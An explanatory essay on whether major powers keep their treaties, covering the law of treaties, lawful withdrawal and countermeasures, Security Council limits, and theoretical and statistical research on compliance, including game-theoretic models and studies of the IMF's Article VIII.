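# Do major powers keep their treaties? Compliance, defection and the limits of Security Council enforcement

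## What does a treaty oblige a state to do, and who can enforce it?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States use treaties to fix borders, open trade, limit weapons and set up organisations such as the United Nations. A treaty legally binds the states that join it, much as a contract binds the people who sign it. But courts can summon either side of a contract, and officials can seize property to enforce it. No world government has those powers over treaties, so a state that breaks one answers mainly to other states.

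A major power, meaning a state so strong that no other state or body can easily coerce it, has less to fear from enforcement than most states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States also hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force, and each of them can block its decisions. Scholars of international relations have long asked whether such states keep promises that have become inconvenient. The question now matters for proposals to limit artificial intelligence by international agreement, since any serious agreement would depend on the United States and China.

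### Joining a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, itself a treaty, sets out the basic rules on treaties. It had 118 parties in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. France has not joined because it objects to the articles on peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, that no treaty may override. The United States signed the convention in 1970 but never ratified it. Courts and governments, including the French and US governments, still treat many of the convention's rules as customary law, which binds states because states generally follow it as law.

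A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First, a representative signs the text, which in most major treaties signals approval but does not yet bind the state. The state then ratifies the treaty by formally telling the other states that it consents to be bound, normally after some approval at home. In the United States, that approval requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state is a party once it has consented and the treaty is in force for it.

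A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has only a limited duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It can end this duty by making clear that it will not join. The United States did so in May 2002 with the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court.

A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision's effect on that state. It may not do so if the treaty forbids reservations or if the reservation would undermine the treaty's object and purpose. If one state exempts itself from a clause, the states that accept the reservation need not apply the clause towards it either. Parties to the same treaty can therefore have different obligations. China and the United States, for instance, are both parties to the Genocide Convention, but each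 made a reservation to the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention makes it "binding upon the parties to it" and requires them to perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Under Article 27, a party cannot plead its own domestic law as a reason for failing to perform. A change of government or a hostile parliament does not release the state from its obligations either.

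Parties must also interpret a treaty in good faith. Under Article 31, they must give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. But each party first interprets the text for itself, and often no one has the authority to overrule it.

### Treaties and political declarations

Governments also sign texts that look like treaties but create no legal duties. In 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which contained detailed promises about borders and human rights that were politically but not legally binding.

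Binding and non-binding agreements can be hard to tell apart. In 2026 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international rules, provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on the problem, whose wording Santalova sets out in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. The conclusions define a non-binding agreement as a written one that, as such, creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The test is whether the participants intended to bind themselves legally.

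A document's title does little to determine whether it is a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* covers conventions, charters, protocols, declarations and memoranda of understanding. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, his statement as chair of the commission's drafting committee, Fife (2026) cited a dispute between Somalia and Kenya as a case where the label was not enough. The ICJ held in 2017 that their "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty.

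According to the commission, a sentence declaring that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. The word "normally" allows for texts that contradict themselves, for example with a disclaimer in one place and a procedure for settling legal disputes in another. Commission members disagreed over whether a disclaimer should even create a presumption that the text is non-binding. Some texts openly combine binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova mentions the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, an African agreement on crime at sea, which is non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance.

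A government that breaks a promise made in a political declaration may lose trust, but it has not breached a treaty, and other states gain no right to set aside their own legal obligations in response.

### Lawful ways out

A party may leave or suspend a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty itself or in the general law of treaties. The simplest ground is a withdrawal clause. Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited US and Soviet missile defences, required six. The departing state judges its own supreme interests, so the clause restrains it mainly by delaying its exit and making it give reasons in public.

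If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from leaving unless it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. The parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree.

Article 60 deals with the case where another party has broken the treaty. Only a material breach counts, which means either an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the victim may then terminate or suspend the whole or a part. With many parties it gets more complicated:

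- The other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party may suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a kind where one state's breach radically changes the position of all the rest.

Disarmament is the standard example of that last situation, because one state's secret rearmament can endanger every other state that keeps to the treaty. Humanitarian protections are an exception to the whole scheme, so one army's abuse of prisoners does not entitle its enemy to abuse prisoners in return.

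Article 62 lets a state withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A treaty that has only become more expensive to carry out falls far short of this standard. A state also cannot use the article to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change. Hungary invoked fundamental change to get out of a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia on dams on the Danube, and the ICJ rejected the argument in 1997.

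### Who can respond to a breach

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the legal consequences of a breach. The state must end the breach, make full reparation for the injury, and still perform the original obligation. These articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on many of them as statements of customary law.

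The injured state is the first to respond, and its main legal tool is the countermeasure. It temporarily stops performing one of its own obligations towards the violator to push the violator back into compliance. If a neighbour seized its ships in breach of a navigation treaty, the injured state might suspend that neighbour's landing rights under an aviation agreement. A countermeasure differs from suspension under Article 60, which affects only the treaty that the violator broke.

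Before taking countermeasures, an injured state must call on the violator to comply and, except in urgent cases, offer to negotiate. Its countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and must end when the violator complies. They may not involve force or violate basic human rights. Other states can demand that the breach stop if the obligation protects a common interest, but the International Law Commission left open whether they may take countermeasures themselves.

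These means of enforcement all work by harming the violator, which favours strong states. The Michigan Journal of International Law article *Strong States’ Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest* argues that powerful states are less likely to face retaliation for violating treaties, and that the harm to their reputations is seldom severe enough to make them comply. This is more plausible when a small state acts alone against a large one than when many states act together or the injured state is itself a major power.

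An international court can generally hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. A state can consent to the jurisdiction of the ICJ, the UN's principal court, through a clause in a treaty or through a special agreement on one existing dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* cites a 1981 special agreement between the United States and Canada over a maritime boundary.

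A state can also file a standing declaration that accepts the court's jurisdiction in disputes with any other state that has done the same. Iceland's declaration brought the number of such states to 75 (Karsu, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, 2026), out of 193 UN members. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them, according to *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026). A declaration may still promise little. Canada rewrote its own in August 2023 to require six months' written notice before another state sues, and Penny regards the narrowed version as effectively a withdrawal.

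That leaves the Security Council, which has five permanent members and ten that the UN General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes in favour and no negative vote, or veto, from a permanent member (Better World Campaign, *UN Explained 2025 Security Council*, 2025). The veto does not apply to procedural questions, and a permanent member that dislikes a draft can abstain and let it pass (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*). Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can impose sanctions or authorise military force, and some of its decisions bind every UN member. But its task is to deal with threats to peace, so it may take no action on a plain breach of a treaty. A permanent member can also vote on Chapter VII measures against itself, and so can veto them.

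### Forms of defection

"Defection" covers all the ways a state can escape a commitment. Refusing to join a treaty fits the word only loosely, because the state never made the commitment, but it also leaves the state free to act.

| Form | Example | Is the state in breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret cheating | The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and went on making biological weapons in secret. | Yes |
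| Open breach | Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. | Yes |
| Evasive interpretation | In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would allow tests of space-based defences. | Only if it acts on a wrong reading |
| Suspension | In 2023 Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, which called the step legally invalid. | Yes, unless it has a lawful ground |
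| Withdrawal | The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice. | No, if it follows the rules for leaving |
| Refusal to join | China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. | No |

These forms can be hard to tell apart, because governments rarely admit to an open breach and usually offer some legal argument for what they do. Russia justified its invasion of Ukraine partly as protecting Russian nationals. Legal experts say this rationale clearly violates international law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A state may also try one form after another, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty.

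International law clearly distinguishes breaching a treaty from lawfully leaving it. Under the International Law Commission's articles, an act is a breach only if the obligation bound the state at the time. Withdrawal ends a state's duties from the day it takes effect, but a state that violated a treaty in 2010 and withdrew in 2020 is still responsible for the 2010 violation.

Breaches and lawful withdrawals need to be counted separately, even though they may feel much the same to the other parties, who lose the restraint they bargained for either way. A tally of breaches alone would omit the United States' departure from the ABM Treaty and the prohibited defences it went on to build, making major powers look more dependable than they are. A single tally of "broken promises" would equate six months' public notice with the Soviet weapons programme, which ran in secret into the early 1990s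 and gave other states no chance to prepare. The precautions differ as well. Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether parties comply, can expose cheating but cannot stop a state from openly leaving. A long notice period helps only with withdrawal, by giving the other parties time to adjust.

Refusals to join should also be counted separately because a state that ratifies only treaties it would have followed anyway will show excellent compliance, even though the treaties may have changed nothing. Compliance means that a state's behaviour matches its obligations, whatever the cause. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010), a review of the research, listed this kind of selection among the field's weaknesses.

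## Why would a powerful state keep a treaty that no one can force on it?

Defenders of international law often quote the American jurist Louis Henkin, who wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations "almost all of the time". In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) note that people keep repeating this claim without evidence. They doubt that anyone could collect such evidence. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the borders it respected against the invasions. The cynical claim that states break treaties whenever doing so serves their interests is just as hard to test, because an analyst can nearly always find some interest that a state served by complying.

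The main explanations for why states keep treaties lead to different expectations about major powers. If states comply because they fear punishment, the strongest should be the least reliable, but strength should matter much less if they comply mainly because of habit, law or mutual advantage.

### Compliance as self-interest

Realists, the scholars who explain world politics by power and interest, expect a state to keep a treaty only as long as the treaty suits it. Machiavelli advised rulers to do much the same in the sixteenth century. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the Cold War, still accepted that states had mostly observed international law scrupulously for four hundred years, as Simmons (1998) recounts in *Compliance with International Agreements*. He attributed this to converging interests or the distribution of power. Raymond Aron, a French realist, warned against judging international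 law by "peaceful periods and secondary problems". On this view, the most informative cases are those in which a treaty forbids a great power something it badly wants.

Contemporary realists count having other parties comply and looking like a reliable partner among a state's interests. With those included, their theory fits almost any behaviour and no longer predicts that a major power will drop a treaty as soon as it becomes a burden. Chayes and Chayes also find it inconceivable that foreign ministries would work so hard on the wording of texts they expected nobody to follow. A realist can reply that each government hopes to bind the others, but that hope makes sense only if some governments do feel bound.

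### The managerial view

Chayes and Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, assumed instead that states tend to comply, for reasons that have little to do with punishment. Officials are short of time, and following an existing rule takes less effort than constantly reassessing its advantages and disadvantages. A state need not join a treaty that harms it, and years of bargaining within and between governments tend to produce a text that most parties can accept. Officials also accept, as most people do, that they ought to obey the law. These reasons don't guarantee compliance in a particular case.

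Chayes and Chayes think that states that fall short of their treaty obligations seldom set out to cheat. A treaty's language may be unclear. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, barred import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, lawyers for the Nixon administration devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales, and it is debatable whether that broke the rule. Other states lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the rest were developing countries that could not produce the data without help. Some obligations also take years to carry out, so a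 state that is still carrying them out may look like a violator.

Scholars call this the managerial school because it treats breaches as problems to manage. It recommends settling disputes about meaning, giving poorer members money and expertise, and making everyone's conduct visible. Punishment is expensive, hard to organise and pointless if nobody meant any harm. Parties can also live with some violations, just as American police tolerate drivers who slightly exceed the speed limit. The United States accused the Soviet Union for years of breaching the ABM Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but stayed in the treaty.

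The argument fits major powers only in part. Any government can refrain from testing a weapon, so incapacity is a poor excuse for breaking a test ban. Incapacity is a better excuse when a treaty requires a state to control private companies. Iraq's secret nuclear programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose export controls were presumably among the best. Ambiguity suits major powers best, since they employ many lawyers and few courts can overrule them. But a state that cheated deliberately would also claim that the treaty was ambiguous. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, SALT I (1972), forbade deliberate concealment, yet the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it worked on them. Chayes and Chayes think both sides expected some probing of this kind.

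### Selection and depth

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high and punishment rare, but denied that this makes punishment unnecessary. They explained why with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. Orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that rehearse less will avoid embarrassment by choosing easier pieces, such as Haydn rather than Mahler or Stravinsky. She cannot judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also allows for the difficulty of the music.

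Governments choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to keep breaking. High compliance could therefore mean either that states will keep any promise without enforcement or that they make only promises that need no enforcement. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how demanding each treaty is. Downs and colleagues call this the treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what they would have done, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend of the preceding years. Later researchers have used statistical methods to address the same problem.

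Several famous agreements were shallow. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The whaling treaties are an even plainer example, described by Raustiala (2000) in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. For most of their history, they set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, and compliance seemed nearly perfect while whale numbers crashed. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures even under these lenient quotas.

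Selection also makes it hard to interpret a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, which Chayes and Chayes cite to show that wilful violation is rare. In two hundred years of US foreign policy, Keohane found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment was inconvenient and compliance was seriously in question. A managerialist can take this as proof that the United States rarely wants to break its commitments, but Downs and colleagues could answer that it rarely signs agreements it would be tempted to break.

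Their own evidence is that enforcement has grown where cooperation has deepened. Under GATT, a government that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995, requires more of its members, and its new procedures made rulings binding unless every member objected. European governments also strengthened their common court as they integrated further. These two examples suggest that the negotiators thought deeper commitments would fail without stronger penalties, but they cannot show that the negotiators were right.

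Some arms treaties are evidence against this. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START, signed in 1991, cut US and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, both without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that no longer exists. This reply is less convincing for the INF Treaty, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet collapse, although Mikhail Gorbachev had already begun to change Soviet policies.

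Their claim that states sometimes cheat on purpose is better supported. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than announced, which neither vague treaty wording nor a lack of resources can explain.

### Punishment in a repeated game

Game theory explains why a deeper treaty should need a stronger threat behind it. Suppose two states agree to limit a weapon, and in each period each state either complies or cheats. If both comply, each receives a payoff of R = 3. If only one cheats, it receives T = 5 and the other receives 0. If both cheat, each receives P = 1. In a single round of this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating.

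Repetition changes the calculation, because a state that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. How much that matters depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1: a point in the next period is worth d points now. Suppose each state complies until it sees the other cheat and then defects for ever, which game theorists call the grim strategy. A state that always complies earns

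R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A state that cheats unseen for k periods earns T in each of them and P ever after:

T(1 − dᵏ) / (1 − d) + dᵏP / (1 − d).

Compliance pays at least as well as cheating if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. For a state to comply, d must be at least 0.5 if the other state notices cheating after one period, about 0.71 if it takes two periods (because d² must reach 0.5), and about 0.93 if it takes ten. A state with a discount factor of 0.6 would earn 7.5 by complying. Cheating would earn it 6.5 if its rival noticed after one period, but 8.9 if its rival took two.

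Both schools can find support here. Transparency shortens k, which makes cheating less attractive, as the managerialists argue. But if the rival notices the cheating and does nothing, the cheating state collects 5 in every period, and no amount of patience makes compliance worthwhile.

The rules on oil tankers show transparency and enforcement working together. Between 1954 and 1978, when an international regime only limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, they discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check for, and almost every owner complied. Managerialists regard this as a model case of transparency. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. That penalty works on individual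 ships, and ports can't use it against a major power.

Downs and colleagues added the depth of tariff cuts to a similar model of trade. Without a treaty, two states each charge a tariff of 100 per cent. Their discount factor is 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts benefit both states more, but the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a violator faces two periods of punishment. Even endless punishment sustains a cut of only 37.19 per cent, which leaves tariffs at about 63 per cent. These figures depend on payoffs that the modellers chose, so they do not show how far a real treaty can go. The general result is that deeper cuts need heavier punishment, and beyond some depth no punishment is enough.

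To deter cheating, the punishment must harm the violator at least as much as cheating would benefit it, regardless of how much the victim suffers. But the law of countermeasures ties retaliation to the victim's injury. A state that gains a great deal by harming each of its partners slightly may therefore benefit from cheating even after lawful retaliation.

The grim strategy has weaknesses. Endless punishment leaves the punisher with a payoff of 1 instead of 3, so both sides have a reason to resume cooperating, and a state considering cheating can foresee that. A single false alarm would also end the treaty permanently. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if few important treaties resemble the prisoner's dilemma. When states agree on a common radio frequency for aircraft, for instance, no state gains by using a different one. They also write that new technology, shifting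 prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

### Reciprocity and retaliation

In the repeated game, the victim punishes a violation through reciprocity, by ceasing to comply with the same treaty. This works only if the victim can withhold something the violator wants. A government would gain nothing by abusing its own citizens because another government abuses its citizens. Retaliation, such as trade sanctions, can punish a wider range of violations, but the state that imposes it bears the cost while every party benefits, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to act.

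Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and is more hopeful than most about solving it. In his model, a powerful state will punish a violation if it harms that state more than imposing sanctions would, counting both material losses and other governments' opposition. The threat deters if sanctions would hurt the violator more than compliance would. A rich state with a large stake in a rule may therefore enforce it for everyone. The United States has often done this in trade. Between 1974 and 1994, it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT. This arrangement leaves a gap when the usual enforcer breaks the rule itself.

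### Reputation

Many scholars explain such compliance by reputation. They argue that a government that breaks one treaty will find others less willing to sign the next. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) sets out a simple version of the theory. Other states expect a government with a good reputation to comply as long as the burden is no greater than some amount X, and one with a bad reputation only up to a smaller amount, Y. When the burden lies between the two, they revise their opinion of a government if its choice surprises them. Behaviour that everyone expected does not affect its reputation. Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho, and a state in a civil war would lose none by neglecting an environmental treaty.

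In the cases that matter most, the temptation to break a treaty may be so great that any state would give in. Observers then expect the breach, and the violator's reputation does not suffer. Guzman accepts that reputation works only at the margin, where it puts "a thumb on the scale" in favour of compliance.

Reputation would restrain a major power most if breaking a treaty on one subject damaged its reputation on every other. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that this happens, because the same state often keeps some treaties much better than others and its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. They compare the state to a teenager who is hired to build a website and botches it. Someone who barely knows him might also decide against letting him look after the house, but a neighbour who has relied on him for years will conclude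 only that he cannot program.

By their reasoning, a breach should reduce trust in another treaty only if similar pressures affect how hard it is to keep each one, and only if the state values the other treaty no more than the one it broke. A recession may push a government to break a trade agreement without giving its military allies any reason to worry. But a government that abandons a treaty it valued highly should alarm its partners in similar treaties that it values less.

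Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, adds that governments decide whether to comply, and governments do not last as long as states. A president with two years left in office will be gone before most of the harm from a bad reputation is felt. A successor can repair the damage fairly easily if foreign observers blame the president personally. If they blame the country's constitution, the damage will last, but no single leader can do much about it. Brewster also objects that reputation theory can explain anything. When the United States raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of WTO rules, one could argue that it had hurt its credibility on every subject, or only on trade in a few politically sensitive goods.

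In security matters, a state that breaks a treaty may suffer less from exclusion from future treaties than from other states' reactions. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that rivals who see a breach as a sign of danger will arm, form alliances and refuse informal help such as military bases. In this account, Soviet violations of wartime agreements helped unite the Western allies at the start of the Cold War. The effect of the breach is hard to separate from that of the act itself, since Soviet control of Eastern Europe would have alarmed the West even if Moscow had promised nothing. Blandford responds that a written commitment makes it easier for many governments to agree that a violation has occurred and to respond together.

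### Officials, legislatures and courts

Some of the pressure to comply comes from inside the state. After the Reagan administration announced its looser reading of the ABM Treaty, Congress insisted that tests of space-based defences follow the traditional one. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check every proposed test against detailed internal rules, and Chayes and Chayes report that it did so conscientiously. But the rules were secret and often depended on design limits that an outsider could not observe, so the United States would hardly have accepted the same assurance from the Soviet Union.

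During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers argued that the United States could lawfully use force only with the approval of the Organization of American States, a regional body. Their advice contributed to President Kennedy's decision to begin with a naval quarantine instead of an air strike, though many international lawyers thought the quarantine was also unlawful. Abram Chayes, the department's legal adviser at the time, was well placed to describe these events but was not a neutral witness.

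In the United States and many other countries, treaties become part of domestic law, so domestic courts may hold the government to them. A legislature can remove that constraint. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), a US appeals court held that Congress may denounce a treaty if it sees fit and that the other branches can do nothing about it.

Simmons explains that leaders may join trade or currency agreements partly because being bound helps them resist lobbies at home. Compliance then benefits them whatever foreign governments do. Domestic politics can also weaken a treaty from the start. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders deliberately keep the penalties in trade agreements low because they expect that a recession or a strong lobby will one day make them want to break the rules.

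### Where size matters

In the repeated game, a major power could have good reason to keep a treaty with an equal but cheat a weaker partner. Suppose it loses little when cooperation with a small state ends, so that its P is 2 instead of 1. If cheating is detected after one period, the discount factor it needs to keep the treaty rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If its partner is another major power, the end of the treaty might start an arms race that leaves both with 0, and the required discount factor falls to 0.4.

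A state's size weakens retaliation against it more consistently. Sanctions against a large economy cost the sanctioner more, and other governments have more to fear from joining in. Expelling the violator doesn't help when a treaty needs wide membership. Brewster notes that, in the case of climate change, exclusion would do more environmental harm than the original violation. This is especially true for the largest polluters.

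Reputation also favours strong states when the parties to a treaty can exclude a cheat from its benefits. Downs and Jones argue that states tend to value their relationships with large states most. A country that cheats a major power therefore gives all its lesser partners reason to worry, while a major power that cheats a small country gives its more important partners much less.

Domestic restraints do not depend on the strength of the other party. An American president faces the same Congress, courts and government lawyers whether the treaty is with Russia or with Iceland. How much they restrain a leader depends on how independent they are and whether they want the treaty kept. Congress held Reagan to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, but it could also have voted to abandon the treaty.

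## How often are treaties kept, and do they change what states do?

Nobody knows what share of treaty obligations states keep. Simmons estimated in 2009 that about 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral treaties were in force. Most contain many separate duties, and no institution tracks compliance with all of them. Researchers therefore usually take one treaty and one outcome, such as trade or child deaths, and compare states that joined with states that did not. These studies measure effectiveness, the change a treaty causes, rather than compliance.

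### A review of 224 studies

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a Canadian specialist in global health law, published the first systematic review of this research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 statistical evaluations of treaties. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 of them gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

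These studies measured different things, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty that cut pollution by 10 tonnes, with a standard error of 5, would score 2, and so would one that cut it by 1,000 tonnes, with a standard error of 500. The scores show how clearly treaties moved outcomes in the intended direction, but not how large the changes were.

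Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect. This does not mean that these treaties do nothing. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that some may lack enough rigorous studies to show a benefit.

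The review's evidence on security looks especially thin, which makes it a poor guide to whether arms control works. It covered 53 treaties across six fields, an average of fewer than nine per field. It included only treaties with more than two parties, which rules out US-Soviet and US-Russian agreements such as SALT I and New START. Its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, described a study centred on health. The protocol's examples of fields to compare were environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade, and its examples of outcomes were economic growth, health and trade flows.

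The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour, and found no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. But few researchers had examined this convention closely. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* identifies only one earlier quantitative analysis, in which Simmons found a weak improvement in measles vaccination and no significant change for another vaccine.

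The good results for trade are also disputed. According to *Big Treaties Small Effects*, neither the tariff treaties that European states signed in the nineteenth century nor those under GATT and the WTO increased total trade among their members. The study itself examines 27 agreements that the United States made under a 1934 trade act. These agreements raised US imports of specific products but not total US imports from the partner countries. Researchers who measure only totals can therefore miss a treaty's effects.

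Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that Hoffman's team linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This supports the argument by Downs and colleagues that deep cooperation needs penalties, over the view of the managerial school. But governments choose which penalties to accept, and those that mean to comply have less reason to refuse them. "Transparency" also covers both governments' reports on their own human rights records and inspections of missile bases, which reveal much more.

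Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. One likely reason is that a government can respond to a broken tariff promise by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty doesn't provide for it.

Studies found that treaties had their largest effects around signing, much smaller ones after ratification and none after entry into force. Hoffman's team attributes this pattern to the negotiations, which bring officials, campaigners and journalists together and may change what governments regard as acceptable. But the same pattern would appear if governments had already decided to change course before they signed.

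### Did the IMF treaty constrain its members?

The best-known attempt to separate these explanations concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examined yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for the others.

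If each restriction counts as a violation, countries kept this promise about 74 per cent of the time, well short of Henkin's "almost all of the time". The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the IMF can approve some restrictions.

In an earlier study, published in 2000, Simmons allowed for economic differences between countries and still found that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein doubted that the treaty caused the difference, because most of the change came before countries accepted the article. Among those that eventually accepted it, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in about the four years before they did so. The IMF had pressed members to remove their restrictions before making the legal commitment.

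This is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised. Von Stein compares it to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Researchers can correct for measurable differences between countries, such as reserves or growth, but a government's determination to open its economy is hard to measure and might lead it both to sign and to comply.

The statistical model that von Stein used to deal with such hidden motives has, in simplified form, two equations:

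tendency to sign = measured factors + u

tendency to restrict payments = measured factors + e

Here u and e stand for everything that the data leave out. If they are unrelated, signatories can fairly be compared with similar non-signatories. If a high u tends to go with a low e, the same hidden motives lead countries both to sign and to comply, so a simple comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Von Stein estimated the correlation between u and e at −0.53 for signatories, on a scale from −1 to 1. In this model, the treaty reduced the chance of restrictions by about 13 percentage points for a country one year past its last restriction, but by only about one point for countries that had gone longer without restrictions.

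Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. The political difficulty of ratification discourages governments that do not intend to comply, and the consequences of openly breaking a promise then restrain those that join. They added that a government which lifts its restrictions in order to sign is already responding to the treaty. On that view, von Stein's evidence of early change could mean Simmons underestimated the treaty's effect.

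Simmons and Hopkins also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. When they removed the correction for hidden motives but kept the rest of the model, the estimated effect rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the drop from 27 points therefore came from other modeling choices, mainly how to account for the time since a country's last restriction.

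Their own method was to match 66 countries that had accepted Article VIII with countries that had not but had closely resembled them over the previous four years, including in how often they restricted payments. They also compared GATT membership and openness to foreign capital, as signs of a will to liberalise. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66.

| Comparison | How much less often signatories restricted payments |
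|---|---|
| Raw difference, all years | 50 percentage points |
| Simmons's model of 2000 | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein's model, one year after a country's last restriction | 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins's matched countries, one year after signing | 24 points (95% confidence interval: 4 to 43) |

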